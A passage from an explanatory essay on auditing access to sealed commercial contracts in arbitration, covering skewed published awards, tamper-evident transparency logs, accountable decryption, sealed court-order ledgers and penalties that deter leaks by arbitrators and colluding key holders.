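The right to object can also make the published rulings misleading. Suppose a supplier wins 60 cases and loses 40 over the same clause, then blocks publication of every loss. A customer, or an AI arbitrator that searches past awards, would find 60 rulings for the supplier and none against it. Before any dispute arises, the companies should agree to let the institution publish the redacted reasons, whoever wins. If they keep the right to object, the institution should at least publish how many rulings on the clause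 it has withheld.

### What filed disputes leave out

Even a complete collection of awards would give a poor estimate of how often a supplier breaks its contracts. At the New York diamond club, members filed about 150 complaints a year, but only 30 to 40 reached a judgment. Bernstein explains that two sides are more likely to settle when they expect a similar result. Awards therefore tend to come from close cases rather than obvious breaches. Many small breaches never lead to a complaint, since few customers would pay a $2,500 filing fee to recover $1,000.

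A record of wins and losses can therefore favor the worse supplier. Consider two suppliers with 10,000 contracts each:

| | Supplier that usually pays | Supplier that always fights |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a breach | 300 | 50 |
| Breaches it settles without arbitration | 290 | 0 |
| Breaches that reach an award | 10 | 50 |
| Awards against it | 5 | 25 |

Both suppliers lose half their cases. The one that always fights loses five times as many cases as the other, although it broke only a sixth as many contracts. Neither the number of losses nor the share of cases lost shows which supplier provides better service. To tell which one treats customers better after a breach, the reader also needs to know how many claims each one settled.

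The institution could publish the number of awards per 1,000 contracts, but it would need each supplier's total number of contracts. Competitors could use that total to estimate the supplier's sales, which a cartel would want to know. A broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 contracts, would reveal less but could make the rate wrong by a factor of ten. The rate would still leave out breaches that customers settled or ignored.

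A list of unpaid awards avoids much of this difficulty because it isn't meant to measure service quality. One unpaid award is a good reason to ask for payment in advance or choose another supplier, however many contracts the defaulter has performed. But a supplier could miss its response times every month, pay every credit it owes and never appear on the list.

A buyer's agent can test the service's speed directly. At $0.012 a call, 1,000 test calls would cost $12. If about 96% came back on time, the measured rate would usually be within 1.2 percentage points of the supplier's true rate, as long as the supplier treated the test calls like any others.

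## Auditing who opened the terms

The supplier and the buyer can limit what the public learns about their dispute, but they also need to know who has read the sealed contracts. If an arbitrator looks up customer C's price as a favor to a friend, the published commitment stays the same and the companies don't notice. An access log records who opened the sealed terms, when and on what authority, so the companies can detect improper access.

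Suppose the arbitrator orders the key holders to unseal the price clause in customer C's contract. The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The arbitrator, on the institution's machine | Someone without permission |
| Clause | Customer C's contract, clause 2 | Reading more than the order allows |
| Time | August 12, 10:04 to 10:19 | Reading before the order or after the case |
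| Legal authority | Hash of the signed order of August 10 | Reading without an order |
| Dispute number | 0417 | Reading for no dispute |
| What left the room | One report of 41 words | A copy of the contract |

Ordinary software usually logs which account opened the terms and when, but not the legal authority for opening them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone had validly given it legal authority. The arbitrator's password might open all 40 customer contracts even though the order covers only one clause of one of them. The design for cryptocurrency payments in *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) logs a hash of the authorization for each decryption, as well as the time and the regulators who took part.

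### Making the log hard to rewrite

A simple way to protect a log is to chain its entries. The program hashes each entry together with the previous hash:

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If the institution later deletes entry 2, every hash from h₂ on changes. But if it holds the only copy of the chain, it can delete the entry and recompute the rest in seconds, so the companies have to save a recent hash themselves to detect the change. To check the chain, they also need all the later entries, including those about other companies.

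A transparency log avoids this with a Merkle tree, the structure that lets the companies open one clause at a time. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites from impostors. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, but a careless or dishonest authority can issue one to the wrong person. Major browsers therefore require evidence that the authority has submitted each certificate to public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. The logs helped expose improper certificates from the security company Symantec.

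Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a specification for these logs, give an example with seven entries, which here could be seven openings of sealed contracts. The log hashes the entries to get a, b, c, d, e, f and j, and then combines the hashes:

- g = H(a, b), h = H(c, d) and i = H(e, f)
- k = H(g, h) and l = H(i, j)
- root = H(k, l)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, and works the same way as opening one clause of the contract. To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator sends the supplier c, g and l, and the supplier uses them to recalculate the root.

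A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the log had three entries yesterday, so its root was H(g, c). The operator now sends c, d, g and l, and the supplier makes two checks:

1. H(g, c) matches the root it saved yesterday.
2. Calculating h from c and d, then k from g and h, and finally H(k, l) gives today's root.

Both calculations use the same g and c, so the operator can't have changed the first three entries. With a million entries, the proof would need at most 21 hashes.

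An institution can afford to run such a log. Feisty Duck, a publisher that covers internet security, reports that a newer, simpler type of log costs about $10,000 a year. That comes to a dollar per contract if the cost is spread over 10,000 contracts.

### Finding an opening that matches no dispute

The supplier's agent could check the log every night:

1. It gets the latest root and a consistency proof from the root it saved the night before.
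2. It downloads the new entries and picks out those about the supplier's contracts.
3. It compares each dispute number with the notices the supplier has received.
4. It checks the reader, clause and time against the arbitrator's order.
5. It asks the institution to explain any mismatch and tells the key holders to release nothing more until it does.

Suppose an entry shows that someone opened customer E's price at 2:14 a.m. under dispute 0533, but the supplier has no dispute with that number. Even if the number is a typing error, the institution should be able to produce the signed order. If the entry instead cites dispute 0417, the dispute is real but its order covers only customer C, so checking dispute numbers alone would miss the problem.

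The agent can find a suspicious entry only if the reader's machine recorded one. It would be safer if nobody could decrypt the contract without first creating an entry.

### Decryption that leaves a record

Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, begins with a teenager who leaves a sealed envelope saying where he is going. His parents can open it if he doesn't come home, and if he does, he can see whether they have. An encrypted file offers no such sign, because anyone with the file and the key can decrypt it without leaving a trace. Ryan therefore puts the key in a hardware device that never releases it:

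1. The arbitrator enters a request to open the clause in a transparency log.
2. The log's operator supplies an inclusion proof for the request, and a consistency proof from the last root that the device saw.
3. The device checks both proofs.
4. If they are correct, it decrypts the clause and saves the new root.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing the device a log that contains the request and the supplier a log that omits it. Each log would pass the consistency checks. To expose this, Ryan proposes that the device sign its latest root together with a value nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. The supplier can then check that the device is using the same log, and the fresh value stops the operator from passing off an old signature as current. If the operator blocks access to the log or the device, the supplier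 should assume that someone has opened the contract.

Everything then depends on the device, and Ryan suggests that an international group of companies with reputations to protect could build it together. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, instead divide the key among several holders, each of whom checks the log before helping to decrypt. They proved with an automated tool that if an encrypted secret gets out, an owner who can check the log will find the decryption request there. The proof assumes that the holders follow the rules and that the secret existed nowhere else. The second assumption isn't true of a contract. The buyer has the June contract and customer C has its own, so a leaked price doesn't prove that anyone opened the sealed copy.

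These checks can be fast. *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version built with secure hardware that decrypted in about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 log entries and identified a malicious reader within 69 milliseconds.

If a program fetches the price before recording the reader's name, a reader can avoid being logged by stopping the program between the two steps. In *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity*, Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2025) combine the steps into a single operation that returns the price and records the reader at the same moment. They prove that this catches every reader who learns the price, provided that readers otherwise run the program as written.

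When software reads the terms, the companies can also audit its permissions in advance. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a key service that gives keys only to programs named in an access policy, and a transparency log that holds a hash of each policy. Outsiders can trace the hashes to the source code. An arbitration institution could use the same design for an AI reviewer, though it doesn't stop a program from leaking information in other ways, such as through its pattern of memory use.

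### Auditing sealed court orders

American judges have a similar problem with secret surveillance orders. When investigators want someone's emails, a judge can order the email company to hand them over and seal the order so that the target doesn't find out. Courts often forget to unseal these orders. Investigators can also abuse the secrecy. In 2016, a Brooklyn prosecutor faced charges of forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest.

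Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a public ledger for these cases:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The investigators post a commitment to their request, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied, with a proof that it stayed within the order.

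When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the investigators can prove that the request matches one of a large group of orders without identifying which one.

The courts also publish totals, such as how many orders they issued for one company's data. Each judge splits their figure into 12 secret shares and sends one to each of the 12 regional appeals courts, which calculate the total by multi-party computation. Each judge's figure stays private as long as at least one of the appeals courts keeps its shares secret.

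| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches a named order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |

Counting how many judges exceeded a limit took much longer, up to tens of minutes in the larger tests. Frankle and colleagues used invented figures and simulated all the courts on one computer, so a real network would probably be slower, but courts need such statistics only once or twice a year. In 2018, MIT News reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges.

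Arbitration institutions could use the same method to publish how many arbitrators opened more than ten price clauses in a year, without naming the arbitrators or the customers. They could also prove that each opening matched one of that month's orders.

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that investigators and a company can defeat the ledger by colluding to post nothing, or to post false records that agree with each other. A judge might discover the collusion if the data turned up as evidence in a trial, but a rival that bought customer C's price would never have to show it to a judge. Sealed contracts therefore need Ryan's kind of lock as well as a ledger.

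### What happens after the reading

A log proves that someone read the terms, but it doesn't record what they did afterwards. If the arbitrator memorizes a figure such as $0.011 or photographs the screen, the entry will show only that a 41-word report left the room. The log also doesn't track copies. More than 200 unauthorized people eventually received the Apple license terms that leaked to Samsung, and a log of the original file would have missed nearly all of them. But a log gives an investigator a short list of people to question first.

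Marking each reader's copy can shorten the list further. *ZK-Trace* (2026) hides a different mark in each participant's copy of a shared AI model. In tests with a single leaker, it identified the right copy in 100 of 100 trials per dataset with 10 participants and 400 of 400 with 40. Groups can blur the marks by combining their copies. With a strict standard of proof, the method traced groups of three in 50% to 65% of trials and groups of five in 5% to 10%.

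Contracts are harder to mark than AI models, which contain millions of numbers. An institution could vary ten harmless details of spacing and punctuation, enough for 1,024 different copies. It couldn't safely vary the words, since this dispute is about the meaning of "return". A marked copy would also have a different hash, so the arbitrator would still need the exact text to check the commitment. The mark also wouldn't help identify a reader who repeats only the price.

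The companies can look for signs that someone has used the information. If the supplier belongs to a public company, investigators could check whether a reader traded its shares before a ruling that affected hundreds of customers. They could also watch competitors' offers. If a competitor narrowly undercuts the supplier in 5% of ordinary negotiations, two such offers would be normal after 40 openings of price clauses. Eight would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand, though they wouldn't show which reader was responsible. If the companies do find a leak, they should follow the FTC's advice to merging companies and establish how much information got out and how the recipient used it.

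Random rehearings guard against a different abuse, an arbitrator taking a bribe to favor one side. If a second panel rehears a random 5% of cases without seeing the first award, and an arbitrator has rigged ten cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them is reheard. Honest panels can disagree, so one different result is weak evidence of bribery. Each rehearing also shows the terms to more readers, whose access needs to be logged too.

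### Making a leak unprofitable

A reader who cares only about money will leak if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. To prevent this, the companies need

p × F > G

where p is the chance of catching the leak, F is the penalty and G is the gain. If the information is worth $50,000 and the companies catch one leak in ten, the penalty must exceed $50,000 / 0.1 = $500,000. Under Stone's draft protocol, an arbitrator would earn 2% of the $24,000 contract, or $480. The threat of losing that fee would deter only leaks worth less than $48.

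It is often cheaper to show the reader less:

| Value of what the reader sees | Penalty needed if the companies catch 1 leak in 10 | Penalty needed if they catch 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000, for all the customer contracts | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| $2,000, for one price without a name | $20,000 | $4,000 |

A ban from future cases can be a large penalty for a busy arbitrator. An arbitrator who decides 200 disputes a year at $480 each earns $96,000, so a ten-year ban could cost $960,000. One with ten cases a year would lose only $48,000 over the same period, and either could recover some of the loss through other work. An AI arbitrator has no career, so the penalty has to fall on whoever runs it.

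The arbitrator could instead post a bond, money that the institution keeps if it proves a leak. At 5% interest, tying up $500,000 costs $25,000 a year, or the fees from 52 disputes. An institution could afford one bond for all its arbitrators. A shared bond would compensate the victims, but it wouldn't deter a dishonest arbitrator unless the institution could recover the money from that person.

Professional liability has a similar weakness. England's Arbitration Act 1996 protects arbitrators from being sued over their work unless they acted in bad faith. A deliberate leak should count as bad faith, but the supplier would have to prove it. Even then, the arbitrator might not have $500,000 to pay, and insurance often excludes deliberate wrongdoing. Liability therefore works better against an institution or law firm with money and a reputation to lose.

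Key holders who collude are harder to catch, because they can rebuild the key without touching the log. Mangipudi, Lu and Kate warn in *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (2021) that colluding holders can do this early, selectively and without detection. One remedy is to pay holders to inform on one another. In a scheme that Gong, Kate and colleagues describe in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2025), the first holder to prove knowledge of the secret gets a reward and all the others pay a penalty. Anyone who colludes therefore risks a partner reporting first. But if three of five holders collude and one reports, the two honest holders also pay the penalty.

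Gong and colleagues avoid this by allowing only certain groups to open the secret. With seven holders, they can choose seven groups of three so that any two holders belong to exactly one group. If two members report, everyone knows who the third was. This makes opening the secret less reliable, because three absent holders can block it. If any three of the seven could open it, blocking it would take five absences.

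Colluders can respond with their own contract that fines informers. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, prove that no scheme can withstand this unconditionally. Their protocol requires only a small deposit, and it still works if the colluders back their fines with a deposit roughly t times larger, where t is the number of holders needed to open the secret. Gong (2025), in *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion*, adds that rewards work poorly when the colluders trust one another completely. Choosing holders with no ties to each other therefore matters at least as much as the size of the deposit.

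### Who audits the auditor

The log's operator can cheat too, by showing different versions of the log to different people or by promising to add an entry and never doing so. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users of Certificate Transparency have to trust each log. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) confirmed this with an automated proof tool and tested two proposed remedies. Having users compare the versions they had seen did not remove the need for an honest log, but sending the log's signed promises to a separate auditor did, because a promise without a matching entry proves that the operator broke it. Google runs such an auditor for Chrome users who opt in.

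The labelling companies could copy this by having the key holders send every signed promise to an auditor outside the institution. Both companies should also save the daily roots, since they have opposing interests and are unlikely to cover up the same opening.

An open log would itself leak information. If it showed that an arbitrator had opened the supplier's contracts with customers A to E, a competitor would have a list of customers to approach. The institution can give each contract a random label that only its parties know, encrypt the entries and publish only the root. Attiya and colleagues hide readers' identities in a similar way. With three possible readers, the log might start with the random mask 101. When the second reader opens the file, the middle digit changes and the log shows 111. An auditor who knows the mask can tell that the second reader opened the file, but the other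 readers can't.

If the supplier asks the log for proof of one entry, the operator learns which contract the supplier is worried about. Treitz notes that browsers don't check for inclusion themselves, partly because their requests would reveal which websites people visit. The supplier's agent can avoid singling out a contract by downloading every encrypted entry. At 500 bytes each, 10,000 entries would take up only five megabytes.

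### What a competition authority should see

The American shipping regulator receives a copy of every service contract. The same rule for agents' contracts would make cartels easier to find, but it would also put millions of prices in one place, where hackers could steal them. A competition authority could start with standing access to the log and the published totals, without waiting for a complaint. If the log showed one neutral opening competing suppliers' volume clauses every month when no customer had made a claim, that would look a lot like AC-Treuhand's work for the peroxide cartel.

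The log wouldn't expose competitors who showed each other their own copies, so the authority should also read some contracts at random. If it opened 1% of them each year, it would have a 45% chance of reading at least one of a cartel's 60 sealed contracts. It would still have to recognize a harmful clause.

To open a company's contracts, the authority should need a legal order and the agreement of several officials. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* requires three of five regulators to take part, and decrypting a record took them under 200 milliseconds on average in its tests. The log should record these openings too, but notifying companies immediately would give a cartel a chance to destroy its records. The authority could follow Frankle and colleagues and post a commitment to its order with an expiry date, after which the companies would learn what it had read. Until then, they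 would see an entry that they couldn't match to any dispute, and they couldn't tell whether the authority or a thief had made it. A zero-knowledge proof that the entry matches a judge's order would show them that the opening was authorized without revealing whose contract the authority had opened.
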